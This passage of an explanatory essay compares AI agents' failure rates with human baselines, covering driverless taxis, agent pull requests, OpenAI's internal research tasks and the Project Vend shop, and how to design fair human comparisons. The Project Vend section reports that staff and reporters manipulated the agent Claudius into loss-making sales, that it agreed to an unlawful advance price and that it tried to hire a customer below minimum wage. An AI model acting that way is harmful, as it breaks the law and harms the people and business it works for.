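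Agents can also gain a lot from asking questions. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed details such as file locations from existing tasks and let agents ask a simulated user about them. In the scores below, a task counts as passed if any of three attempts succeeded.

| Type of task | GPT-5.2 without questions | GPT-5.2 with questions | Gain for other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using software tools | 42% | 74% | 21 to 32 points |
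| Office work | 34% | 40% | 4 to 7 points |
| Coding | 69% | 91% | −1 to 4 points |

The other models gained little on coding partly because they rarely asked questions. GPT-5.2 asked a question in 81% of its coding attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 11%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Even with questions, Claude Opus 4.5 passed only 78% of the software tool tasks, compared with 100% when the instructions were complete. But it scored 100% because the researchers kept only tasks that it and two other models had already passed.

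Questions also take the user's time. When the instructions described the user as a busy executive, Sonnet 4.5 asked fewer than half as many questions as when they described a supervisor waiting to help. Its average gain in partial progress fell from 26 points to 17. *Asking What Matters* (2026) warns that too many questions can waste the user's effort without improving the result.

Human help with one difficult step can be enough for an agent to complete a task. In Wang and colleagues' study, Manus failed a data analysis task because it couldn't navigate the file folders. After a person collected the files, it produced a correct spreadsheet and finished the analysis 68.7% faster than the person working alone. Neither this study nor the feedback and question experiments measured whether agents warn people about delays, although a warning can greatly reduce the harm a failure causes.

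People, like agents, improve with feedback. *More than a Judge* (2026) found that human software testers wrote better reports after receiving feedback from an AI system, and that some of the improvement carried over to later tasks. Comparing an agent's first attempt with a person's revised work therefore overstates the agent's shortfall, though the agent might still do worse if both could revise.

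### Errors that many workers share

The damage from failures also depends on whether they happen together. If one of a firm's ten bookkeepers misunderstands a new tax rule, the mistake affects about a tenth of the clients. If ten copies of one agent do the work and one misunderstands the rule, the others probably will too, because they all run on the same model.

Suppose each workforce handles 100 sets a month and gets 4% of them wrong on average. If the errors are independent, the firm will almost never see more than ten in a month. If all copies of the agent always fail together, the firm will have no errors in 96% of months and 100 errors in the rest. A senior accountant who can correct ten sets a month could cope only with the independent errors. However, once someone finds a shared mistake, a single change to the instructions may fix it for every client.

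Using several different models helps less than it might seem. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly. If *n* equally accurate forecasters have errors with correlation *ρ*, averaging their forecasts reduces random error as much as averaging this many independent ones:

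*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro cites earlier research that puts the correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3, which would make three people equivalent to 1.9 to 2.5 independent forecasters. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from different questions and because a surprising event makes almost everyone wrong in the same direction.

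Models shared errors in other tests too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found error correlations of 0.64 to 0.67 on estimation questions after limiting the influence of extreme answers. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more correlated than others. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to share more errors, so the problem may not disappear as models improve.

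People in the same profession share errors too, because they learn from the same textbooks, follow the same rules and use the same software. In the audit survey, the most common reasons for signing off early were a belief that the step was unnecessary and a lack of time, and either could affect a whole office at once. Models may have learned some of their shared errors from people. Spiro found that human forecasters' biases across five topics before ChatGPT's release closely resembled the models' (correlation 0.87). Five topics are too few to support a firm conclusion, though, and the resemblance disappeared in later questions.

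None of these studies measured how often two accountants make the same mistake, so the human correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 may be too low for a profession with shared training. But if it is roughly right, a second AI model would probably miss more of an agent's errors than an equally accurate human reviewer would.

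## Failure rates of AI in use compared with human rates

Outside tests, people and AI systems rarely get the same jobs or the same grader, so any human failure rate has to come from existing records, such as police reports or software project histories. Some of these records make a fairly good baseline after a lot of adjustment. Others are no help, and commentators then compare the AI system with perfect performance.

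### Driverless taxis

Driverless cars have the most developed human baselines of any AI system in everyday use. Waymo, an American driverless taxi company, publishes a running comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel and had been in about 183 crashes that injured someone. Waymo estimates that average drivers would have had about 1,020 such crashes over the same distance in the same areas.

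Waymo's researchers calculate the human crash rate from police-reported crashes and total miles driven in each city. They count only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road that Waymo's cars use, which excludes freeways, and give more weight to the parts of the city where Waymo drives most. Location matters because the human rate is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix. Comparing Waymo's San Francisco cars with Phoenix drivers would suggest that the cars had 66% fewer injury crashes, when the right figure is 90%.

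The comparison must also define failure the same way for AI and humans. Waymo must report any contact that causes damage, and in 41% of its reported crashes the impact changed the vehicles' speed by less than one mile per hour. People seldom report such minor crashes to the police, so Waymo bases its main comparison on more severe ones.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
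|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car (or the human driver's) | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last adjustment is for human crashes that never reach the police:

corrected human rate = reported rate / (1 − share unreported)

The American road safety regulator estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Correcting for this by dividing by 0.68 raises the human rate of injury crashes from about 2.56 to 3.77 per million miles. Even without the correction, Waymo would have 74% fewer injury crashes than people instead of 82%, and 49% fewer in Los Angeles instead of 65%. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for airbag and serious-injury crashes, so if some of those crashes also go unreported, the table understates how much lower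 Waymo's rates are.

The correction would matter far more for minor crashes. Waymo's page says that 60% of crashes that only damage property go unreported in one place, and 69.7% in another. The first figure would multiply the human rate by 2.5 and the second by 3.3, which is a good reason to leave minor crashes out of the comparison. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), an early company paper, rejected a comparison with police-reported collisions for the same reason.

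*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarizes the peer-reviewed studies that developed this method. The first, in 2024, covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes but only 55% fewer police-reported crashes of all kinds. The most recent, in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo's newer data show the same pattern, with 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections against an expected 404 for human drivers. The reduction was much smaller for front-to-rear injury crashes, with 88 against an expected 169. The counts include crashes regardless of fault, so some of the 88 were presumably human drivers hitting a Waymo from behind.

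Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, reports that some safety advocates consider the company's data incomplete. This objection applies most to the serious-injury figure, because Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, and marks the severity as unknown if it can't get the report in time. The 95% reduction in serious crashes comes from about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%. If three more turned out to be serious, the estimate would fall to 90%. Missing reports could change the figure noticeably, but dozens of serious crashes would have to be missing to eliminate the reduction. The figures also combine deaths with serious injuries, so they can't be used to compare deaths alone.

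Another objection is that the average driver is a low standard, because the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. Insurance claims, which don't depend on police reports, offer a partial check. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall. Compared with people driving the newest cars, which have modern driver assistance, the differences were nearly as large, at 86% and 90%.

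The gap between driverless cars and human drivers narrowed much more when the comparison was with people who drive for a living. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Waymo's driverless crash rate in San Francisco was close to that of ride-hail drivers, while its rival Cruise's was higher than Waymo's. But the comparison included minor crashes and only about one million driverless Waymo miles, so it is weak evidence about injuries today.

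These baselines are not fully matched, since people and Waymo's cars made different trips and different systems recorded their crashes. Waymo says that no perfect comparison exists. But the results agree in direction across several levels of severity, two kinds of record and two groups of human drivers, which makes them much more convincing than any single percentage. They don't settle how safe a driverless car should be, because the law requires careful driving rather than average driving.

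### Code changes in public projects

Software has plenty of human data too, but people and agents choose their own work. On GitHub, a website where many projects keep their code, anyone can propose a change by opening a pull request, which the project's maintainers then merge or close. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that maintainers accepted 83.8% of pull requests written with Claude Code, compared with 91.0% of human ones. The agent's rate was therefore about 16 points below full acceptance, but about 7 points below the human rate.

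*Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) covers far more pull requests, all for code that sets up servers and networks. Some, but not all, of the agents' pull requests included a disclosure that an agent had written them.

| Who wrote the change | Pull requests | Merged | Gap from people overall | Gap from people in the same repository |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 199,343 | 78.9% | – | – |
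| Agents, undisclosed | 27,842 | 87.4% | +8.5 points | −4.0 points |
| Agents, disclosed | 10,779 | 76.3% | −2.6 points | −10.4 points |

The undisclosed agents look better than people overall, but worse than people working in the same repository (where a project keeps its code). This is another case of Simpson's paradox, like the example of the accounting firm with simple and messy clients. Agents probably did more of their work in repositories that merge nearly everything, such as those where one person both writes and approves the code. The standard errors are small, so chance is unlikely to explain the reversal.

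Relative to people in the same repositories, disclosed agents did about 6 points worse than undisclosed ones. Maintainers may be stricter when they know an agent wrote the code, or people who submit an agent's code as their own may check it more carefully first because their name is on it. The merge rates can't separate these explanations.

The mix of tasks is another problem. *Who Writes the Docs in SE 3.0?* (2026) found that agents had written 1,478 of the 1,997 documentation pull requests in its sample. Documentation is relatively easy to get accepted. In *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026), OpenAI's Codex had an acceptance rate of 92% on documentation and 83% on average across task types. GitHub's Copilot averaged only 45%, so a single rate for "agents" depends heavily on which agents are in the sample.

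Agents are at a disadvantage because their changes are larger. Their median pull request in the infrastructure study was 302 lines when undisclosed and 247 when disclosed, compared with 71 for people. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), which summarizes earlier research, notes that maintainers merge large changes less often. It also reports that agents' pull requests were most often rejected because reviewers abandoned them, they duplicated other work, or they failed builds or tests. Only failed builds or tests clearly indicate a fault in the code, since reviewers can abandon a pull request without finding anything wrong with it.

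Different kinds of reviewers also grade human and agent work. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compared reviews of human and agent pull requests in the same repositories. Among pull requests that got a review, people alone reviewed 25% of the human ones and 8% of the agent ones. AI reviewers handled most of the rest, either alone or alongside people. About a quarter of people's comments on agent pull requests were instructions to an agent. Some agents therefore got help during review, so the final merge rate partly measures how good that help was.

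The clearest evidence on reviewers comes from *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), which compared 1,059 agent and 953 human pull requests meant to make software run faster. The same maintainers had reviewed both sets.

| Outcome | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the author approved it | 35% | 53% |
| Merged after such approval | 95% | 96% |
| Merged without such approval | 12% | 61% |

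Together, these figures imply that about 41% of the agents' pull requests and 80% of people's ended up in the software. But people merged much of their own unapproved work, which most agents can't do. If only merges by someone other than the author count, the rates are 39% for agents and 35% for people, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

On the same pull requests, agents were 39 points behind people or 4 points ahead, depending on the comparison. The second comparison probably excludes too much, because it leaves out cases where developers merged their own pull requests after a colleague approved them, which happens often. Approval by someone else is the better criterion, and by that measure agents were 18 points behind. Even that gap may come largely from one project, crewAI, where maintainers approved 31 of 283 agent pull requests and 205 of 284 human ones. If those are part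 of the main sample, as they appear to be, the approval rates everywhere else were about 44% for agents and 45% for humans.

In most of these studies, agents' changes were merged somewhat less often than people's in the same projects. People's changes were merged only 79% to 91% of the time, so quoting an agent's rejection rate alone overstates its shortfall relative to people by 9 to 21 points. But all of these rates measure whether a change was merged, and maintainers can merge bad code or reject good code. In METR's blind review, maintainers accepted only 68% of human changes that projects had already merged.

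### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI has published estimated success rates for agents used by its own research staff, but no human rate to compare them with. The latest estimates are in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November and described in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). In October, agents completed 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human help, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models.

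*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) converts the last figure to a 75% failure rate. Neither EconoTimes nor The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports a human completion rate, so readers have to supply one themselves, as with the Remote Labor Index. The estimated hours, like METR's task lengths, measure how big a task is, not how often a person would finish it.

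OpenAI explained more of its method in an earlier report in September. An AI classifier judged whether each task succeeded, and the researchers left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If 100 tasks included 37 successes, 43 failures and 20 uncertain outcomes, the published success rate would be 37 ÷ 80, or 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 37% to 57%. This range is only an illustration because OpenAI changed its method for the November comparison.

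Requiring agents to work unaided greatly lowers their measured success rate. In the September report, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, so counting those successes would have more than doubled the unaided success rate for that period. Human researchers also get help. At OpenAI, they can ask other teams technical questions in an internal channel, and at least one team used to hold office hours for this. A researcher who needed a colleague to fix a broken server would fail if held to the same requirement as the agents.

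The success rate also depends on which tasks researchers choose to delegate. It will be higher than it would be on all their work if they delegate only tasks that look manageable, and it will understate improvement if they give harder tasks to agents as they improve. OpenAI warns that changes in delegation prevent the figures from isolating changes in capability, so the rise from 23% to 46% doesn't mean that agents became twice as good.

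METR's RE-Bench provides a rough human figure for a different set of research tasks. Kinniment, Lajko and colleagues collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts at its seven open-ended machine learning problems. The expert scored above zero in 82% of attempts and matched or beat a strong reference solution in 24%. OpenAI's agents, at 35%, would be 47 points behind people on the first criterion and 11 points ahead on the second. Neither gap means much, because the tasks and graders were different, but the 58-point swing shows how important it is to measure a human rate on OpenAI's own tasks.

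*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses OpenAI's internal data to argue that agents are far less capable in real work than benchmarks suggest. By Naam's calculation, benchmark trends imply that the best agents in September could do 26.7-hour tasks with 80% success, while OpenAI's data imply a task length of about 12 minutes, a 133-fold difference.

Naam is right that agents do worse on messy internal work than on clean tests, but a fixed 80% success threshold, like METR's 50% one, doesn't account for how often people fail. Some delegated tasks may be impossible, such as finding a bug that doesn't exist, and Naam lists this among the objections to the argument. If OpenAI's researchers succeeded unaided at only 75% of even the shortest tasks, they would have no 80% horizon. There would still be a gap between benchmarks and real work, but part of it would come from the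 tasks rather than the agents.

### A shop run by an agent

In 2025, Anthropic and the evaluation company Andon Labs let an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, run a small automated shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claudius found suppliers well enough but lost money, partly because staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. *Project Vend*, Anthropic's report on the experiment, concludes that the company would not hire Claudius to run its vending business.

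The shop did better in a second phase, with newer models, better tools and stricter procedures. For example, Claudius could now see what it had paid for its stock and had to check prices before making an offer. Anthropic reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared and that the shop expanded to New York and London. Anthropic then invited reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* to try to trick Claudius. The OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025) puts the losses from the trials at more than $1,000.

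The obvious human baseline is the failure rate of new businesses. In the United States, roughly one in five closes within its first year, and about half close within five years. It is not unusual for a new shop to lose money in its first month, so a reader who expects a human shopkeeper to make a profit immediately will judge Claudius too harshly.

But survival rates are a very poor baseline for this experiment. A firm usually closes when its owner runs out of money or patience, whereas Anthropic covered Claudius's losses. The shop stayed open and added branches, so it was a success by the survival criterion. It also had free premises and people who stocked the shelves and rescued it from trouble with customers, which made its results look better than an independent shop's would have been. On the other hand, few shopkeepers have to serve a newsroom whose staff have been assigned to get things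 for free. And a failure rate can't be calculated from one agent-run business, even one with several branches.

A matched test would give an office worker the same stock, tools and pranksters for a month, and would show which of Claudius's mistakes were specific to an AI system. Claudius was willing to set a price for onions months in advance, which a 1958 US law forbids. Most human shopkeepers have never heard of that law and might well have agreed too. Claudius also tried to hire a customer as a security guard for less than the minimum wage, which fewer shopkeepers would have done.

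### Company AI projects

Two of the best-known failure rates in AI have little to do with how well agents work. People usually credit the first, that 80% of AI projects fail, to a 2024 report by RAND, an American research institute. RAND took both that figure and the claim that other technology projects fail half as often from research it cited, as ITPro correctly reports. RAND itself interviewed 65 AI experts about why projects fail. Tom's Hardware's *Research shows more than 80% of AI projects fail* credited the 80% to RAND's research and changed the comparison from ordinary technology projects to technology startups.

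If 80% is twice the ordinary failure rate, the ordinary rate must be about 40%. Without a definition of failure, nobody can tell whether that is right, because the surveys that Jørgensen collected put ordinary software failures at about 10% for cancellations and typically 50–80% for missed targets. An 80% cancellation rate would be about eight times the ordinary rate. If failure means missing targets, 80% would be at the upper end of normal, and AI projects couldn't fail twice as often as most others, since doubling any rate above 50% gives more than 100%.

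The second claim has a clearer source. *The GenAI Divide* (2025), by the MIT Media Lab group MIT NANDA, concluded that 95% of organizations were getting "zero return" from generative AI. Estrada (2025), in *MIT report*, described this as 95% of pilots failing, and the claim spread in that form. Investors took it as a judgment of AI as a whole, though Fortune (2025) noted that the research hadn't found exactly that.

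The criterion for success was demanding. Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025) quotes the finding that 5% of pilots were "extracting millions in value", while the vast majority had no measurable effect on profit and loss. A pilot that saved a company $200,000 a year fits neither description. Plenty of other useful software would fail this test too. An accounting firm relies on its email system, for example, but would struggle to show how much profit it makes from it.

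A failure rate depends on which organizations are counted as well as on how failure is defined. Rossman Partners' *State of AI Report by MIT* says that 60% of organizations had evaluated an AI system built for their own work, 20% had piloted one and 5% had one in production. A quarter of the organizations that ran a pilot therefore got a system into production, which makes the failure rate per organization 75%. The 95% without a system in production includes organizations that never tried one. For general tools such as ChatGPT, more than 80% had run pilots and about 40% had deployed one, so roughly half of those that tried the tools deployed them. Some of the pilots that had not led to deployment may have been unfinished.

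The 95% failure rate for AI pilots is weak evidence that AI projects fail unusually often, because ordinary projects can look just as bad under a strict definition of failure. One such definition gives Flyvbjerg's collection of projects a failure rate of 99.5%. The lower rate for AI pilots doesn't mean they do better than projects such as railways, because the criteria differ and a pilot is a cheap experiment that a company often runs to find out whether an idea is worth pursuing.

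The project failure rate is even weaker evidence about agents. Many of the pilots tested chatbots and other tools that don't do a job on their own, and projects often failed for human reasons. RAND's experts blamed leaders and technical staff who wanted different things, and the MIT group blamed software that fitted badly into the way people worked. Suppose the accounting firm's agent closes 98 of 100 sets of accounts correctly, but half the clients refuse to share their bank statements with it and the partners cancel the project. The project has failed even though the agent's failure rate is 2%. If the agent instead gets 40 sets wrong and the partners keep it because nobody checks its work, the project will count as a success in the survey.

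## Choosing a human baseline for an evaluation

Waymo's researchers had to adjust police records heavily because the police hadn't collected them to judge driverless cars. Someone designing a new evaluation can avoid most of that work by deciding beforehand which people to compare the agent with, and under what conditions. Many designers skip this step or don't explain how they did it.

### How often evaluators measure people

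Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, assessed ten popular agent benchmarks against their own checklist. Six reported how people performed. The four that didn't were SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Lancer and KernelBench, which test programming, and τ-bench, which tests customer service. Only MLE-bench, a test of machine learning engineering, reported any measure of statistical significance. *FlyAOC* (2026), a test of agents that gather facts about fruit fly genes, attributes such omissions to the cost of long agent runs.

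Less prominent tests are probably less likely to include human results, though some developers acknowledge the omission. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) applies Zhu and colleagues' checklist to its own test and names the lack of a human baseline as the main gap.

A published human baseline may still be poor. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, drew up a checklist for designing, running and reporting human baselines, and used it to review 115 of them. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to reliably measure the difference between people and AI, although developers often cite such baselines when they call their models "super-human".

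*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the details missing from reports of human baselines can matter. Of 101 reports on tests that ask AI models about images, 52 had no human baseline, another 28 gave a human score without the number of people, and only one mentioned a time limit. The researchers then had people answer 960 such questions under different conditions. People got 67% right when they saw the image for 80 milliseconds and then read the question, and 81% right when they read the question first and looked at the image for as long as they liked. Thirteen of 20 AI models beat people under the first condition, and six did under the second.

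Companies that use agents often have no human baseline either. In a survey for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 39% of teams compared their agents with an alternative such as existing software or human workers, and 26% said that no meaningful baseline existed. One team's agent had replaced a mix of HR staff and software, so there was no single worker to test, but the team could have tested the whole old process.

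### Which people to compare with

The right people depend on the decision that the evaluation is for.

| Human baseline | Decision it suits |
|---|---|
| Average worker in the occupation | Forecasting how AI will affect jobs |
| Best expert | Forecasting when AI will exceed what people can do |
| Person who would otherwise get the job | Replacing or hiring a worker |
| Person using AI | Replacing or hiring, where staff already use AI |
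| Team with review | Buying a finished service |
| Careful, competent worker | Approving a safety-critical use |

A forecaster should usually report baselines for both the average worker and the best expert, because an agent that beats the average worker can still be far behind the expert. Neither baseline matters much for a hiring decision. An accounting firm, for example, can only hire from the people who apply at the wage it offers, and the person it hires will probably use whatever AI tools the firm already has. If nobody applies, the alternative to using the agent is leaving the accounts unclosed.

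Someone buying a service should compare finished products, because that is what the suppliers sell. Suppose the firm's bookkeeper closes 70% of accounts correctly, and a senior accountant then finds and fixes a share *c* of the wrong ones. If *h* is the bookkeeper's success rate, the client receives correct accounts at a rate of

*h* + *c*(1 − *h*)

With *c* = 80%, the firm's success rate after review is 94%. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time would reach 92% with the same review. Review shrinks the gap from 10 points to 2, but the senior accountant has to fix 32 of the agent's sets, compared with 24 of the bookkeeper's. A client who compared the agent's unreviewed 60% with the firm's reviewed 94% would see a gap of 34 points, most of it due to the senior accountant. The calculation assumes that the agent's mistakes are as easy to spot as the bookkeeper's, which won't be true if the agent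 invents plausible figures.

### The careful and competent driver

British law sets the safety standard for driverless cars above that of the average human driver. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the transport secretary to write safety principles intended to ensure that the cars are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that their use makes the roads safer than they would otherwise be. The Act therefore uses two baselines, the safety of a careful and competent driver and the safety of the roads without driverless cars.

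The government's consultation on draft principles, *Automated vehicles* (2026), closed on September 9, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The consultation document explains that average drivers include people who have the skills but aren't always careful, and people who are distracted or drunk. The difference between average and careful drivers could therefore be large. If a tenth of all driving is careless, distracted or drunk, and leads to crashes ten times as often as careful driving, the average crash rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 times the careful rate. A car that only matched the average would then crash nearly twice as often as a careful driver. In this example, a car with 82% fewer crashes than average, which is Waymo's figure for injury crashes, would also crash much less often than a careful driver.

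Law reform bodies had earlier considered two other standards: being safer overall than the average driver, and being as safe as a driver who doesn't cause an accident. The second standard selects on success. "Careful and competent" avoids this by selecting people for how they drive, so it can include a careful driver who has crashed. Similarly, a firm could define a careful bookkeeper as one who checks every balance against the bank statement, but not as one who has never made a mistake.

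The British standard is weak as a baseline because nobody has measured it. The government decided against a numerical target because driverless cars have covered too few miles in Britain to test one, and because police crash records are unreliable in some areas. It proposes to judge behavior instead, such as how well a car anticipates hazards. That could work for approving a car, but it gives no human failure rate to compare with the car's. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a definition that would be more useful to evaluators. For one type of automated system, it would define a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter the training program for driving examiners. An evaluator could recruit such people and test them.

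Some people told the government that even this standard was too low for machines that never get tired. Others feared a higher one would delay cars that are already safer than most drivers. A human baseline can't settle that argument, because it is about how much risk to accept.

### The case against a human baseline

The best argument for omitting a human baseline comes from Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*. Their test, MBABench-2.0, has 101 tasks in which an agent builds a financial spreadsheet from scratch. To pass, the agent must answer every question about the numbers correctly and follow nearly all of the other rules (up to 128), such as stating units and keeping fixed numbers out of formulas. The best agent passed 16% of the tasks. Poeltl and colleagues report no human pass rate and explain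 why.

Their first reason is that the standard comes from the work. A company valuation is right or wrong whoever produced it, and a buyer who overpays because of a bad spreadsheet is no better off if most analysts would have made the same mistake. Their second is that a human pass rate depends on how experienced the people are, how long they get and whether anyone reviews their work. There is no standard choice for any of these, and different choices could produce very different rates for the same tasks. They add that a reliable baseline would need several qualified people per task, and the hardest task would take an experienced modeler an estimated 33 hours.

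Kang and colleagues' results support the second reason. Earlier researchers had reported a human score of 99% on one image test, but Kang and colleagues' participants scored no higher than 61% in any of the four conditions, probably in part because they couldn't read small details on their screens. People also misuse low human rates, as when software developers excused bad overruns by pointing to an even worse industry average.

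Poeltl and colleagues are right that some conclusions need no human baseline. Their test can rank agents and track progress without one, and it shows that agents rarely meet a standard written by finance experts. But when the paper concludes that agents still fall short of what "professional settings demand", many readers will infer that professionals meet those demands. The paper's introduction mentions a counterexample from 2008, when an unclear spreadsheet led Barclays to buy 179 more assets from Lehman Brothers than it intended.

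It is hard to guess how often professionals would pass. A modeler who gets every number right and follows each of the other 128 rules 98% of the time, independently, would pass about 90% of tasks under the test's limits on violations. If the modeler followed each rule 95% of the time, the pass rate would fall to about 39%. This is only a rough illustration, because people who know a rule tend to follow it throughout. But it shows that the pass rates of two excellent modelers could differ by about 50 percentage points, which is a reason to distrust any single human rate, especially an assumed one.

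Neither people nor agents have a standard setting for measuring failure rates. Poeltl and colleagues found that the same model's pass rate changed greatly with the software around it, so they tested more than 20 combinations and reported them all. They could also report several rates for people, such as one for modelers working alone to a deadline and another for modelers whose work a colleague has reviewed. Kang and colleagues suggest a simpler solution, agreeing on one fixed set of conditions and calling the result a reference rather than a ceiling on human ability. Reporting two settings is more informative, and is the better choice when there is money for it.

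A less demanding option is to calibrate the grader on human work. Poeltl and colleagues calculated that a perfect spreadsheet would pass 94.6% of the time despite errors by their AI judge. They also checked that model solutions could satisfy all the judge's rules, but they modified those solutions where necessary. Nobody graded ordinary professional spreadsheets the same way. Grading twenty would give only a rough pass rate, but it would show whether good everyday work usually passes. When METR did this with human code, maintainers accepted only 68% of it.

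Human work can also reveal mistakes in the answer key. Zhu and colleagues describe a check of 500 reference answers in BIRD, a test of database queries, that found 11.65% were wrong. An expert who made no mistakes might match only about 88% of such a key.

A human baseline is expensive but not prohibitive. Having three modelers each do the same 20 tasks would cost $54,000, at an average of nine hours a task and $100 an hour. Poeltl and colleagues spent more than $57,000 running the agents.

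A fixed standard is still appropriate when the law sets the requirement, or when the harm from a failure doesn't depend on how well people usually do the work. For example, a payroll tax payment has a correct amount and a due date, and a firm can't excuse a late payment by showing that other firms pay late too. The human failure rate can still help evaluators judge whether the standard is achievable and what would follow from not using the agent, but it isn't a reason to lower the standard.

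### When to borrow a rate

Evaluators who can't test people may take a base rate from past records. They then have to choose which class of past cases to use, and there is no rule for finding the correct one (the reference class problem). But a borrowed rate only has to be better than the assumption it replaces.

When readers would otherwise assume 100%, there is a simple test. Let *h* be the true human success rate and *b* the borrowed one. If *h* is below *b*, the borrowed rate is always closer to the truth than 100% is. If *h* is above *b*, it is closer as long as *h* − *b* < 1 − *h*, which means

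*h* < (1 + *b*)/2

The 86% success rate from Jørgensen's freelance marketplace is a more accurate baseline than assuming people always succeed, unless their true success rate is above 93%. For the 62% rate on larger jobs, the threshold is 81%. The popular figure that 40% of large software projects succeed is more accurate than assuming perfection only if the true rate is below 70%, which it probably isn't for most small tasks.

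The accounting firm can use several classes of past closings to get a range of baselines. Of its last 200 closings, 30 needed correction, a failure rate of 15%, but staff who knew the clients did most of those. Of 12 closings by new staff, 4 needed correction, a failure rate of 33%. The rate for new staff is more relevant to a decision to hire someone, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from 14% to 61%.

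Both rates also leave out errors that nobody noticed. For about $3,200, the firm could pay a senior accountant to recheck 40 of the 170 accepted sets. If 6 of the 40 (15%) were wrong, the failure rate for all closings would rise from 15% to 15% + 0.85 × 15%, or about 28%, and the success rate would fall to about 72%. The new staff's success rate presumably needs a similar correction. If unnoticed errors were equally common in their accepted work, it would fall from 67% to about 57%.

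The firm can then report that people probably succeed at between 57% and 72% of closings, so an agent at 60% could be anywhere from 3 points ahead to 12 points behind. The firm should explain that this range reflects the choice of reference class as well as chance, and state the human rate at which its conclusion would change, which is 60% here. Because 60% lies inside the range, the firm can't tell from the records whether people or the agent do better, and a direct test might be worth the money. If every plausible reference class had put the human rate above 80%, the firm could have concluded that people do better without running a direct test.

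Evaluators should also say which way a borrowed rate is likely to be wrong. *CogArena* (2026), which gives AI agents psychology experiments, takes its human results from earlier studies and labels each by how directly it comes from the original data. It also gives a good example of a warning about direction. For one task, it says its pictures are probably easier than the photographs in the original study. If so, people would score higher on the new pictures than they did on the photographs, and comparing agents with the old human score makes the agents look too good.

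If a borrowed rate measures something else, such as cost overruns, or if nobody can tell how the records were chosen, it is better to report the agent's result alone and state that the human rate is unknown.

### A baseline for the bookkeeping agent

Suppose the firm runs the test to decide whether to use the agent for its 100 clients' monthly accounts instead of hiring another bookkeeper. The senior accountant already corrects the bookkeepers' mistakes and has time to correct 25 more sets of accounts a month. The firm can therefore accept an agent whose percentage of correct sets is up to 25 points lower than a new bookkeeper's, and it writes this limit down before anyone sees a result.

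Next, the firm defines failure. A set of accounts fails if it is missing on the fifth working day or contains any error when checked against the client's papers. Graders also keep separate counts of serious errors, such as a missed tax payment, and of invented figures, because the failure rate alone doesn't show how common either is. To check the criterion, the firm resubmits February's accounts as March's, and none should pass. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that did nothing would pass 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o passed.

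The baseline should use people the firm would otherwise hire. The firm advertises for temporary bookkeepers at its usual wage and hires 20, using its normal interview and no extra skills test. Each learns the software on a practice set, then gets five randomly assigned clients and a working week to close their books. They receive the same papers, instructions and client notes as the agent. They may use the AI assistant built into the software, because the firm's staff do, but not the agent. Hiring 20 people limits how much one careless person can affect the result.

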